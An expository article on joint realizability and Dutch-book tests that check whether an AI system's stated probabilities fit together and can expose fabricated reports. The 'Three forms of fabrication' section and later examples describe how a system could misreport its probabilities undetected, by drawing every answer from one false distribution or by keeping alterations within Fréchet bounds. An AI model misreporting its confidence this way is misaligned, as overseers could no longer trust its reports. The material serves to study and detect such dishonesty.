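# Joint realizability tests: checking whether an AI's reported probabilities fit together, and whether that can expose fabrication

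## What a joint realizability test asks

A joint realizability test checks whether a single state of belief could have produced all the probabilities that an AI system states about related events. The smallest case involves two answers. One user asks the system how likely it is to rain in Paris tomorrow, another asks how likely it is to stay dry, and the system answers 60% to both. Either number could be a sensible forecast on its own, but no single state of belief could have produced both, because the probabilities of rain and no rain must add to 100% and these add to 120%.

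Real systems give such answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label fitted a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of the model's first output token favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

### Events, atoms and bets

An *event* is something that turns out either true or false, such as rain in Paris tomorrow. The event is the state of affairs itself, so two phrasings of the same event should get the same probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which applies tests of this kind to language-model agents, treats this agreement between phrasings as a precondition for coherence. A *report* is a probability that the system states in answer to one question, such as 60% for rain in Paris tomorrow.

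*The Measurement Problem Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2023) borrows an example with three events from the philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky: rain in Paris, rain in Madrid, and rain in both. An *atom* is a logically possible assignment of true or false to every event, such as rain in Paris, no rain in Madrid, and so not rain in both. Three events have eight true/false combinations, but four of these are logically impossible (it cannot rain in both cities while Madrid stays dry, for example), which leaves four atoms.

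A *probability distribution over the atoms* gives each atom a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding to 1. For example, each of the four atoms could have a weight of a quarter. The probability of an event is the total weight of the atoms in which it is true. A set of reports is *coherent*, or *jointly realizable*, if a single distribution over the atoms reproduces every report exactly. The second term is the natural one when the question is whether one belief state could lie behind the reports. Suppose one system reports 0.6 for Paris, 0.5 for Madrid and 0.3 for both, and another reports 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. In each case the three numbers determine all four weights.

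| Atom | Weight if the reports are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | Weight if the reports are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in both cities | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rain in Paris only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rain in Madrid only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rain in neither | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 set is coherent. The other set would need a negative probability for a dry day in both cities, so no distribution fits it. Any two of its three numbers are compatible, and the conflict appears only when all three are considered together. This is why we test answers jointly and not two at a time. Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, calls such data "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent".

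There is a second way to describe the same failure, in terms of money. Treat each report as a fair price, so that a report of 60% means the system will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the reported probabilities that makes a profit however the events turn out. Against the two 60% reports about Paris, a bettor sells the system a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain, collects $1.20, and pays out exactly one dollar whatever the weather. In general, let $p_i$ be the report on event $i$ and $b_i$ the number of tickets the bettor buys on it (negative if the bettor sells). The bettor's profit in atom $\omega$ is

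$$\sum_i b_i\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ is true in that atom and 0 if it is not. A Dutch book is a choice of the $b_i$ that makes this sum positive in every atom. Against the reports 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, it is enough to sell one ticket on Paris, sell one on Madrid and buy one on both. The bettor clears 10 cents if it rains anywhere and $1.10 if it rains nowhere.

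In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) report that a real model assigned a 40.00% probability to a stock's next return landing in one range, 38.33% to the adjoining range, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. Buying a ticket on each narrow range and selling one on the wide range earns 3.34 cents whatever the return is.

The two descriptions always agree because a set of reports is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it, a theorem from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). This equivalence also turns the test into a computation. Nobody has to place a bet. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld's *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011), de Finetti did not want people to take the betting literally, and used it to define probability for an idealised agent. The size of a sure profit means little unless the total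 stake is capped, since a bettor could otherwise multiply every stake by a thousand. Without a cap, the test only needs to check whether a sure profit exists.

### Coherence, accuracy, calibration and honesty

Coherence is a relation among the reports themselves. Three other properties, which people easily mistake for it, relate the reports to something outside them.

Accuracy is how close a report is to what happened. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is about frequencies over many reports. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the usual definition, under which about 80% of the propositions to which a calibrated system assigns 80% are true. A report is honest when it agrees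 with what the system's own information and processing support.

A set of reports can be coherent without being accurate, calibrated or honest. Suppose a system forecasts rain in a desert town for 100 days. Its internal processing supports a 10% chance each day, and it rains on 10 of them. But each morning it reports 90% for rain and 10% for no rain. The two reports add to 100%, and the weather on one day does not logically constrain the weather on another, so all 200 reports together are coherent. They are also inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.73 where a constant report of 50% would have scored 0.25. They are uncalibrated, because it rained on only a tenth of the days given a 90% chance. And they are dishonest, because the processing supported 10%. Andrews and Sarkar have a starker example, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150% and who is coherent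 whatever anyone asks.

A system's answers can also be calibrated without fitting together. Suppose that in the same town, all ten wet days fall in the second half of the period. A system reports a 10% chance of rain every day, which is calibrated. When asked about the chance of no rain, it answers 100% on each of the first 50 days and 80% on each of the last 50. Those answers are calibrated too, because all of the first 50 days and 40 of the last 50 were dry. But the two reports add up to 110% on each day in the first half and 90% on each day in the second. Li and colleagues make this point about how developers evaluate models, noting that good calibration on one form of a question does not establish that the answers agree across forms.

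The literature most often confuses honesty with calibration. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" for what is really calibration, since it aims to make a model's 80% mean an 80% chance of a correct answer. The difference matters because, as Keeling and Street note from earlier work, a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes the two by defining "faithful calibration" as a match between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, regardless of outcomes. That is close to honesty as defined here, provided the model has an internal confidence to measure.

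Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current methods would measure such beliefs correctly. For instance, a stated number is one random draw from several that the model could have given. Because of this uncertainty, honesty is better defined by what a system's information and processing support than by what it "really believes". The coherence test doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs, because it applies to their responses. Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether these responses correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. The uncertainty becomes a problem when someone treats a test result as evidence about honesty.

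### Three forms of fabrication

A *fabricated report* is a stated probability that does not express what the system's own information and processing support. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, and some fabrication seems to involve none. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied three families of small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one of them, internal activity predicted fairly well how often the model would get a question right (a correlation of 0.80), but its stated confidence was represented along an almost unrelated internal direction. The model had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not express. The result shows that such a gap can exist, but it does not show how common the gap is in the strongest systems.

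Fabrication can take three forms, and the test should bear on them very differently.

- *Numbers invented separately for each question.* Nothing makes such numbers fit together, so the test should catch them readily, provided that the questions have logical links. (For events with no logical connection, any probabilities at all are coherent.)
- *Well-supported numbers altered on selected questions.* Here the test can catch a clash between an altered answer and an untouched one, but only if the tester asks about both and the alteration is large enough.
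- *Every answer drawn from one false distribution.* These reports are coherent by construction, so the test should never catch them, however many questions the tester adds.

In the two-city example, the test catches a large alteration but misses a smaller one. Suppose the system's processing supports a probability of rain of 0.6 for Paris, 0.5 for Madrid and 0.3 for both, and the system alters only the last number. If it reports 0.05, the probabilities of rain in Paris only, Madrid only and both cities would have to add up to 1.05, so the set fails because the total exceeds 1. If it reports 0.2, they add up to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for a dry day in both cities, and the altered set passes.

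*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses selective clashes to measure deception. It compares a model's answers to a simple question and a related, more complex one, treats the simple answer as the model's belief, and counts a contradiction as deceptive behaviour. It reasonably sets aside consistent error by not counting a model as deceptive when it is wrong on both questions. But a model may also contradict itself because the complex question is harder, and the contradiction alone does not distinguish that from deception. The measure would also miss deception by a model that gave the same false answer to both.

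### Where the idea comes from and why it attracts interest

The English mathematician George Boole raised this question in the 1850s, when he asked which numerical relations must hold among the frequencies of logically connected events. He called these relations "conditions of possible experience", and in a letter that Arthur Cayley printed in *On a Question in the Theory of Probabilities* (1862), he equated them with the conditions for the data to be consistent. In the 1930s de Finetti extended the idea from recorded frequencies to personal opinions. Pitowsky later recast Boole's conditions as the flat faces of a geometric solid, for use in quantum mechanics. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to AI forecasters, testing GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts with known logical relations. In 2026 Andrews and Sarkar replaced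 selected checks with the full test for a given set of events.

Fluri and colleagues took up the idea because AI systems may come to give answers that no human can grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and anyone can check that before the tournament starts. The tester doesn't need to know any outcomes, so the method also works for events that are decades away or that nobody will ever observe. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internals either, so an outsider who can only send questions can run the test. Fluri and colleagues also suggested that consistency tests might one day detect lies, on the assumption that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true. That assumption is plausible if a system invents its numbers one at a time, but doubtful if it can compute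 every answer from a false distribution, because the arithmetic is the same whether the distribution is true or false.

A failed test shows at least that no single probability distribution is consistent with all the reported probabilities, so one or more of them must be wrong. It does not show which are wrong, or whether the cause was fabrication, random variation between answers or a misread question.

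According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), if a model passes the full test, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational. But a pass shows only that some probability distribution fits the answers. Often many do, and the system need not have used any of them. A pass is also provisional, because one more question can turn it into a failure, whereas a failure stands however many questions are added.

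## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

The strength of a joint realizability test depends on which questions the tester asks, because a pass holds only for those questions. It also depends on how the tester collects the answers. A system that is given all the questions at once can make its answers consistent, and a model's stated probability can differ from the probability it gives to the word "yes".

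### Events with known relations

The tester must know which combinations of true and false are possible. The safest way to ensure this is to take a quantity that has one value, divide its range into bins that don't overlap, and build every event from those bins. Andrews and Sarkar do this with a stock's daily return. Exactly one of "the return falls in the lowest bin" and "the return does not fall in the lowest bin" must be true, which the tester can see without using judgement. Li and colleagues get the same certainty for text classification by repeating the same paragraph in every question, which defines three labels and states that exactly one applies.

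Templates extend the method to other subjects. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes filling fixed logical patterns either with fictional entities, to test logic separately from knowledge, or with real content, to test what the model believes. With fictional content, the tester can also know the right answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses three families of synthetic questions with exact correct probabilities, and a fourth that turns real claims into fiction so that models cannot answer from memory.

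Alternatively, a model can write the linked questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) started with questions drawn from prediction markets and news articles and had GPT-4o combine them. A model scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, the researchers kept the top 200 for each type of check, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended relation. This method can use questions that people really ask, but the relation between them is only as certain as the model's judgement. Such questions need a lot of screening, as Feng (2026) shows in *JevBench*, a benchmark for models that return probabilities over listed answers. One model proposed 1,697 rewordings and rejected 529 of them, and a second model rejected 345 more. A third model then checked 40 of the rewordings that Feng used and still found one invalid.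 An error rate like that has little effect on a benchmark average, but it matters a great deal if someone accuses a system of fabrication because of one failure.

A wrong assumption about how two questions are related creates a false failure. Suppose a help desk asks a system "Which team should own this request: billing, engineering or retention?" and, separately, "Should billing own this request?" The system's underlying probabilities are 40% for billing, 24% for engineering, 16% for retention and 20% for some other team. The first question forces a choice among three teams that together have 80%, so billing gets 40/80, or 50%. The answer to the second question is 40%. A tester who treats the two questions as the same records a 10-point contradiction, even though both answers come from one distribution. The tester can prevent this by stating in both questions that exactly one of the three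 teams should own the request.

Feng checked how often this ambiguity could explain real failures. It could explain 35 of the 464 failures in which yes/no questions disagreed with a forced choice, and 161 of the 272 in which Feng had replaced an option with "none of the other options". Bins of a quantity can also fail to cover every outcome, because a stock that no longer trades has no return. For questions about a day years ahead, Andrews and Sarkar therefore tell the model to assume that the stock is still trading.

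Wording that makes a negation logically exact can also make it harder to read. Feng made negations with templates such as "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" Across 21 small open models, the probabilities for a question and its negation added up to within 5 points of 100% in only 7% of tests with templates, compared with 42% with natural wording. In 87% of the failures with templates, the model gave both questions probabilities on the same side of 50%, as would happen if the added words had no effect on its answer. Bins avoid most of this problem because "falls in" and "does not fall in" are both exact and easy to read.

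It also helps to fix the list of questions before seeing any answers. Feng's software stops with an error if the code that builds the questions tries to read a model's output. Every model then gets the same questions, and nobody can choose questions that a particular model will fail.

### Links that constrain the answers

A set of questions is useful to the extent that the answers to some limit the answers to others. Reported probabilities for unrelated questions always pass the test, however many there are, because treating the events as independent and multiplying the probabilities gives a joint distribution that matches every report.

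| Link | Example of what coherence requires | Does "50% to everything" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | If A is 0.6, "not A" must be 0.4 | Yes |
| Partition into four | If three parts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the fourth must be 0.1 | No |
| Conjunction | If A is 0.6 and B is 0.5, "A and B" must lie between 0.1 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Conjunction with disjunction | If A is 0.6, B is 0.5 and "A and B" is 0.3, "A or B" must be 0.8 | Yes |
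| Conditional | If A is 0.6 and "B, given A" is 0.5, "A and B" must be 0.3 | No |

With either a negation or a partition, the other answers determine exactly what the last one should be, but a partition can make a small bias easier to see. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to a total that was off from 100% by 6.4 points on average, and the total for all three labels was off by 14.1. Jev gave each single label about 4.7 points too much, and adding up all three labels includes that excess three times.

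Asking only about individual events and their conjunction leaves a wide range of consistent answers, and the lower limit on the conjunction weakens as the number of events grows. If three events each have a probability of 0.6, the lower limit on all three happening is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, which rules out nothing. In Feng's benchmark, the lower limit for conjunctions of three or more events ruled out nothing in 84% of tests, and the upper limit for disjunctions ruled out nothing in 76%. Models passed these two checks about 98% of the time, but they passed only 35.5% of tests of whether such a conjunction was no more probable than its least probable part. Averaging all these checks would therefore make the models look better than they are. For two events, adding a question about "A or B" leaves only one consistent value for P(A and B), because P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B) + P(A and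 B).

Conditional questions impose an exact constraint, provided that the condition has some chance of being true. If the system gives A a probability of zero, any answer to "B, given A" fits. Feng left conditionals out because a text may already have settled the condition, and a question that supposes the opposite may then have no right answer. That is less of a problem for future events. Among the 2024 models that Paleka and colleagues tested, conditional checks were the best indicator of forecasting accuracy. The size of a model's violations on these checks correlated with its Brier score at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for negation checks. The sample of models was small, and accuracy is different from honesty, but these results are a reason to include conditionals where they make sense.

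The last column of the table matters because an uninformative system can do well on a careless selection of links. Feng included a dummy model that ignores its input and spreads probability evenly over the available answers. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, while the best of the 21 real models scored 83.9. The dummy failed mainly where the tester changed the options. For instance, if two of four equally likely options are merged, the merged option should get 50%, but the dummy gave each of the three remaining options a third. Better links cannot expose every uninformative system. Li and colleagues point out that a system that always answers 1/3 for each of three labels and 2/3 for each negation passes all their checks.

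### Separate or shared sessions

Andrews and Sarkar's baseline puts each question in a fresh session, where the model cannot see the other questions or its answers to them. They chose this format because, in ordinary use, related questions come from different people. It also suits a test for fabrication, because a system that has invented 70% for an event can easily give 30% for the negation if it can see the first number. Separate sessions prevent this, so the answers will fit together only if each session arrives at the same distribution, accurate or not, or by luck.

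Separate chats must not share memory or files. If the questions are asked in a shared session, the tester can at least avoid revealing how they are linked. When Li and colleagues sent Jev ten linked questions in one request, they shuffled the questions and gave them meaningless labels.

The effect of asking questions together in one request depends on the system. Bundling the questions changed Jev's answers by 0.0116 on average, about the same as repeating a question (0.0118). In Feng's benchmark, 19 of 21 models passed every test of whether the other questions in a request affected an answer. The two that did not were OpenThai-SystemOne, which processes the questions as one sequence, so each answer depends on the questions before it, and Bespoke-Nimble-9B, whose prompt for each question includes all the others. When Feng reversed the order of the questions, answers stayed within 5 points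 in only 13% of tests for OpenThai-SystemOne and 4% for Bespoke-Nimble-9B.

### What counts as the answer

A fabricated report is by definition a stated probability, so a test for fabrication would naturally use the number the system writes. The tester can also use token probabilities. To do this, the tester instructs the model to answer yes or no, reads the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and rescales them to add to 1. This requires technical access that an outside tester may not have.

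A model's token probabilities and its stated probabilities can disagree badly. Li and colleagues used both readouts on Qwen3.8-27B with the same questions. For a label and its negation, the token probabilities added up to about 74% on average and the stated probabilities to about 105%. The sums missed 100% by an average of 29.3 points for token probabilities and 12.2 for stated ones. The earlier paper *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024) also looked for disagreement, comparing models' stated answers with the predictions they made when completing a text. A tester who mixes the two readouts in one set may create a contradiction that neither would show alone.

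A third option is to ask the same question repeatedly. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a model answers each of 175 short, clear questions 20 times, and another model sorts the answers into mutually incompatible groups. This shows whether the model has a stable answer. But the share of "yes" answers can't substitute for a probability, because a system whose processing supports a 60% chance of rain could reasonably answer "yes, probably" all 20 times. It is better to ask for a probability each time and average the results.

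Probabilities need to be reported precisely because rounding alone can make them fail the exact test. Three equally likely outcomes reported as 33% each add up to 99%, which is incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places. Rounding then moves each report by at most 0.00005, so it can give a bettor a sure profit of at most 0.00005 per dollar staked. Whole percentages would raise that limit to 0.005, more than twice the average incoherence they found in their baseline. Extra decimals help only if the model uses them. Qwen3.8-27B stated 960 probabilities but used only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

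### How much the format changes the result

Andrews and Sarkar measured the effect of many of these choices on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They showed it 60 days of an unnamed stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 linked events about the next day's return. They repeated this five times for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. Their measure was the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stake. Before they varied the format, the average was 0.002067, or about a fifth of a cent (95% confidence interval 0.001471 to 0.002737). The profit was at least a tenth of a cent in 48 of the 100 cases and at least one cent in 6.

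| Change to the baseline | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Supply the frequency of each bin over the 60 days | Fell |
| Tell the model to count the frequencies and then adjust them by judgement | Rose sharply |
| Name the company | Rose somewhat |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Rose sharply |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Fell |
| Ask about two events together, neither of which contains the other | Rose |
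| Ask about all 14 events together | Fell almost to zero, about the level of rounding |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Fell modestly |
| Add an irrelevant note from the person asking | Rose for most of the seven notes, by up to about ten times |

The first two rows show that supplying the frequencies helped but telling the model to work them out hurt, possibly because supplied figures give every session the same starting point, while sessions that do their own counting and adjusting can arrive at different figures. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation. Averaging did little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence.

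The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Both raised incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from an optimistic note about the stock and from a self-described amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same note appeared in all 14 questions, so differences between prompts cannot explain the effect, but a constant anchor could. If the anchor pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, then 30% for an event becomes 34%, 70% for its complement stays at 70%, and the total rises to 104%.

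Asking about all 14 events together produced the largest improvement, but this is weak evidence of honesty. An honest system that doesn't think through related events unless it sees them would fail in separate sessions and pass in a shared one. A dishonest system that needs to see its earlier answers to keep them consistent would do the same. The separate sessions provide the real test, while the shared session shows whether the system can make its answers fit together when it can see them all.

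These results come from one model and one subject, and the direction of the effects could differ with others. They are still a good reason to keep the wording identical apart from the event, and to publish the format with the result. The date in the question may also matter. The average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080 for a trading day two, five or ten years ahead.

### A set of 14 questions from four bins

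To build the 14 events, Andrews and Sarkar divide the return by the standard deviation of the stock's previous 60 daily returns, a measure of how much it usually moves. The result, *z*, falls in one of four bins, called atoms: B0 (below −1), B1 (from −1 up to 0), B2 (from 0 up to 1) or B3 (1 or more). The four atoms have 16 subsets. Removing the empty subset, which is impossible, and the full set, which is certain, leaves 14 events. Here they are in complementary pairs, with the reports a coherent system would give if it assigned probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20 to B0, B1, B2 and B3.

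| Event | Report | Complement | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.15 | B1, B2 or B3 | 0.85 |
| B1 | 0.35 | B0, B2 or B3 | 0.65 |
| B2 | 0.30 | B0, B1 or B3 | 0.70 |
| B3 | 0.20 | B0, B1 or B2 | 0.80 |
| B0 or B1 | 0.50 | B2 or B3 | 0.50 |
| B0 or B2 | 0.45 | B1 or B3 | 0.55 |
| B0 or B3 | 0.35 | B1 or B2 | 0.65 |

Once the system has reported on B0, B1 and B2, coherence determines the other 11 answers. Suppose its processing supports the distribution above, but it understates the risk of a sharp fall by reporting 0.05 for B0 and raises B2 to 0.40 to compensate. If the tester asks only about the four single bins, the reports add up to 1 and pass. With all 14 questions, the false reports change the required answer for the eight events that contain B0 or B2 but not both. For example, "B0 or B1" must drop from 0.50 to 0.40, and "B2 or B3" must rise from 0.50 to 0.60. If the system changes only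 seven of the eight, the set fails. In separate sessions it has to make all eight changes without seeing its other answers, which is easy only if it works from the same false distribution every time.

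## Checking small groups of answers with Fréchet bounds

The easiest way to test the answers is to check two or three events at a time. The *Fréchet bounds* are the lowest and highest values that the probability of a conjunction ("A and B") or a disjunction ("A or B") can take, given the probabilities of its parts. They are implicit in Boole's work of 1854, and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. If a reported probability falls outside its bounds, the set of answers is incoherent, but falling inside them proves coherence only in the smallest cases.

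### Two events

Suppose a system reports *a* for A, *b* for B and *x* for "A and B". These three numbers determine the weights of all four atoms, none of which can be negative. Jha and Nechita (2024) derive the Fréchet bounds directly from this constraint in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*.

| Atom | Weight | Condition for a weight of zero or more |
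|---|---|---|
| A and B | x | x ≥ 0 |
| A only | a − x | x ≤ a |
| B only | b − x | x ≤ b |
| Neither | 1 − a − b + x | x ≥ a + b − 1 |

Putting the four conditions together gives

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1)\;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B)\;\le\; \min(a,\,b).$$

The weights in the table always add up to 1, so any *x* inside this interval yields a genuine distribution. For these three reports, then, passing the check is proof of coherence. The bounds for "or" follow because P(A or B) = a + b − x. Substituting the largest and smallest possible *x* gives

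$$\max(a,\,b)\;\le\; P(A \text{ or } B)\;\le\; \min(1,\; a+b).$$

Suppose the system reports 0.8 for rain in Paris and 0.7 for rain in Madrid. Its report for rain in both cities must then lie between 0.5 and 0.7. A report of 0.4 fails because rain in neither city would need a weight of 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.4 = −0.1. A report of 0.75 fails because rain in both cities cannot be more probable than rain in Madrid. A report of 0.55 passes, with weights of 0.55 for both cities, 0.25 for Paris only, 0.15 for Madrid only and 0.05 for neither.

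People also make that last mistake, which psychologists have studied since the 1980s as the conjunction fallacy. Across the 21 small models that Feng tested, the probability given to a two-event conjunction was at most 5 points above this upper limit in only 55% of tests on average.

If the tester also asks about "A or B", there are four Fréchet bounds to check, but Feng shows that three of them are redundant. The four reports fit together exactly when the reports for "and" and "or" add up to *a* + *b* and the report for "and" is no higher than either *a* or *b*. The lower limit on "and" then holds because the report for "or" cannot exceed 1.

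Filipp and Svozil describe the two-event case geometrically in *Boole-Bell-type inequalities in Mathematica*, following Pitowsky. They treat *a*, *b* and *x* as the coordinates of a point. The four atoms are the points (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), and a report is coherent exactly when its point lies in the solid with those four corners. Each condition in the table corresponds to one face of the solid. Any list of events has a solid like this, called the *coherent polytope*, usually in many more dimensions.

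### Any number of events

For *n* events with reports $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the bounds become

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Bigr)\;\le\; P(\text{all})\;\le\; \min_i p_i,$$

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\; P(\text{at least one})\;\le\; \min\Bigl(1,\; \sum_i p_i\Bigr).$$

The lower limit on "all" comes from the probabilities that each event does not happen. If three events have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their probabilities of not happening are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that at least one does not happen is at most the sum of these, 0.6, so the probability that all three happen is at least 0.4.

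*George Boole and the Bell inequalities* notes that equality can hold in each of the four limits, so none can be tightened without more information. A pointer that stops at a random place on a circle of circumference 1 can illustrate each case. Each event gets an arc as long as its probability, and happens if the pointer stops there. If all the arcs start at the same place and run in the same direction, the shorter ones lie inside the longer ones. The probability that all the events happen then reaches its upper limit, and the probability that at least one happens reaches its lower limit. If the arcs instead run end to end, the probability of at least one reaches its upper limit, which is the sum of the probabilities or, once the arcs fill the circle, 1. The probability of all reaches its lower limit when the arcs for each event *not* happening are laid end to end.

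However, two reports can each be at the limit of their bounds and still be incompatible. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and the system reports 0.5 for "all" and 1 for "at least one". Each report is within its bounds. But if all three events happen together half the time, each happens only when the other two do, so the probability of "at least one" must also be 0.5.

### Three events that pass in pairs and fail together

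Probabilities can pass a check on every pair of events and still not fit together, as the following example shows. A system gives Paris, Madrid and Rome each a 0.5 chance of rain, and gives every pair of cities the same probability *q* of rain in both. The Fréchet interval for each pair runs from 0 to 0.5.

| q | Does every pair pass? | Lowest possible chance of rain somewhere (1.5 − 3q) | Is the whole set coherent? |
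|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Yes | 1.20 | No |
| 0.15 | Yes | 1.05 | No |
| 0.20 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |

The third column comes from inclusion–exclusion. Adding the three single probabilities gives 1.5, but this counts days with rain in exactly two cities twice. Subtracting the three pair probabilities, each *q*, corrects that but leaves out days with rain in all three cities, which have been added three times and subtracted three times. If those days have probability *t*, the chance of rain in at least one city is 1.5 − 3*q* + *t*, which is at least 1.5 − 3*q* because *t* cannot be negative. For the first two sets, this lower bound exceeds 1, so no distribution fits them, and a bettor could make a sure profit against either.

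For q = 0.20, a distribution does exist. It assigns 0.2 to each of the three atoms with rain in exactly two cities, 0.1 to each of the three with rain in exactly one, 0.1 to the atom with no rain in any city, and 0 to the atom with rain in all three. These weights add up to 1. The probability of rain is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 in each city, and the probability of rain in both cities of any pair is 0.2.

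The weight on a day that is dry in all three cities is 1 − (1.5 − 3q + t), or 3q − 0.5 − t. Neither this weight nor t can be negative, so q must be at least 1/6. This threshold is exact because the set is possible at q = 1/6, with a weight of 1/6 on each of the six atoms in which it rains in one or two cities.

A more intuitive argument gives the same number. If three cities are each either wet or dry, at least two must have the same weather on any day, so the probabilities of a match for the three pairs must add up to at least 1. With single probabilities of 0.5, each pair is wet together with probability *q* and dry together with probability *q*, so it matches with probability 2*q*. The total for the three pairs is 6*q*, so *q* must be at least 1/6. Jha and Nechita use the extreme case, *q* = 0, in which every pair would always have opposite weather. This is possible for any two cities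 but not for all three.

For three events and their three pairs, Jha and Nechita give the complete list of 16 conditions. Twelve are the pairwise bounds. Writing $q_{12}$ for the report on events 1 and 2 together, the other four are

$$p_1+p_2+p_3-q_{12}-q_{13}-q_{23}\le 1$$

and three of the form

$$q_{12}+q_{13}-q_{23}\le p_1,$$

with each event taking a turn as event 1. The second form catches a different mistake. Suppose the single probabilities are still 0.5, and the system reports 0.4 for Paris and Madrid, 0.4 for Paris and Rome, but only 0.2 for Madrid and Rome. Every pair passes, but 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5. If Madrid and Rome both usually share Paris's rain, they must share more of it with each other.

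Pairwise checks can miss many incoherent sets of probabilities. Jha and Nechita calculate that if the single probabilities are all 0.5 and each pair's probability is picked uniformly at random from its Fréchet interval, only a third of the resulting sets are coherent. The proportion rises to a half when the single probabilities are all 1/3 or less. Real systems do not pick numbers this way, so these figures are not detection rates. But they suggest how much a joint test could add when a system invents each number separately and keeps every pair's probability within its interval.

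### When pairs are enough

The tester's questions form a graph, with a dot for each event and a line between two dots if the tester has asked about their conjunction. Jha and Nechita cite proofs that pairwise checks suffice exactly when the lines form no closed loop. Without a loop, if the reports pass the pairwise checks, one can always build a distribution that matches them, one event at a time. For example, if the tester asks about Paris with Madrid and Madrid with Rome, one can sample the weather in Paris first, then Madrid's given Paris's, then Rome's given Madrid's. Asking about Paris with Rome closes the loop, and the new report may conflict with the other two.

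Vorob'ev proved a general version in 1962 that covers groups of more than two events and outcomes other than true or false. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) extends the theorem beyond probabilities.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of 12 language models to estimate the probability that each model assigned to a statement, and to the same statement given another one. They used a form of probability in which a statement may be true, false or neither. Few pairs of statements were exactly coherent, but most were close. The median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. Because they tested each pair separately, this does not establish that one joint distribution covers all the statements. Coherent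 pairs would guarantee one if the pairs formed no loops, but these form many, because the study compared each believed statement with every other statement that the model did not reject.

### What the checks are good for

Once the answers are collected, a computer can check four conditions for each of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred events in a fraction of a second. Collecting the answers takes longer. The shorter version of Feng's benchmark sends 1,248 requests, which would take the fastest model under a minute and the slowest about two hours. Feng's software stores the answers, so a tester can change the scoring without collecting them again.

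If a conjunction is outside its bounds, the tester also knows which answers to recheck, because at least one of the three reports involved must be wrong. In the stock-return example from Andrews and Sarkar, the reports for two narrow ranges did not add up to the report for the wide one, so the clash involved only three of the 14 answers. *Contexts in quantum, classical and partition logic* says that a joint probability outside its bounds could come from "fundamental measurement errors", from "cheating" or from quantum "magic". Only the first two are possible for an AI system, and the tester cannot use the bounds to tell them apart.

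The bounds also show how far a system could alter an answer and still pass the check. For a conjunction of two events, the interval's width is the smallest of *a*, *b*, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. With reports of 0.8 and 0.7, the width is 0.2, so a system whose processing supports 0.68 for rain in both cities could report 0.52 and pass. If both reports are 0.5, the width is 0.5.

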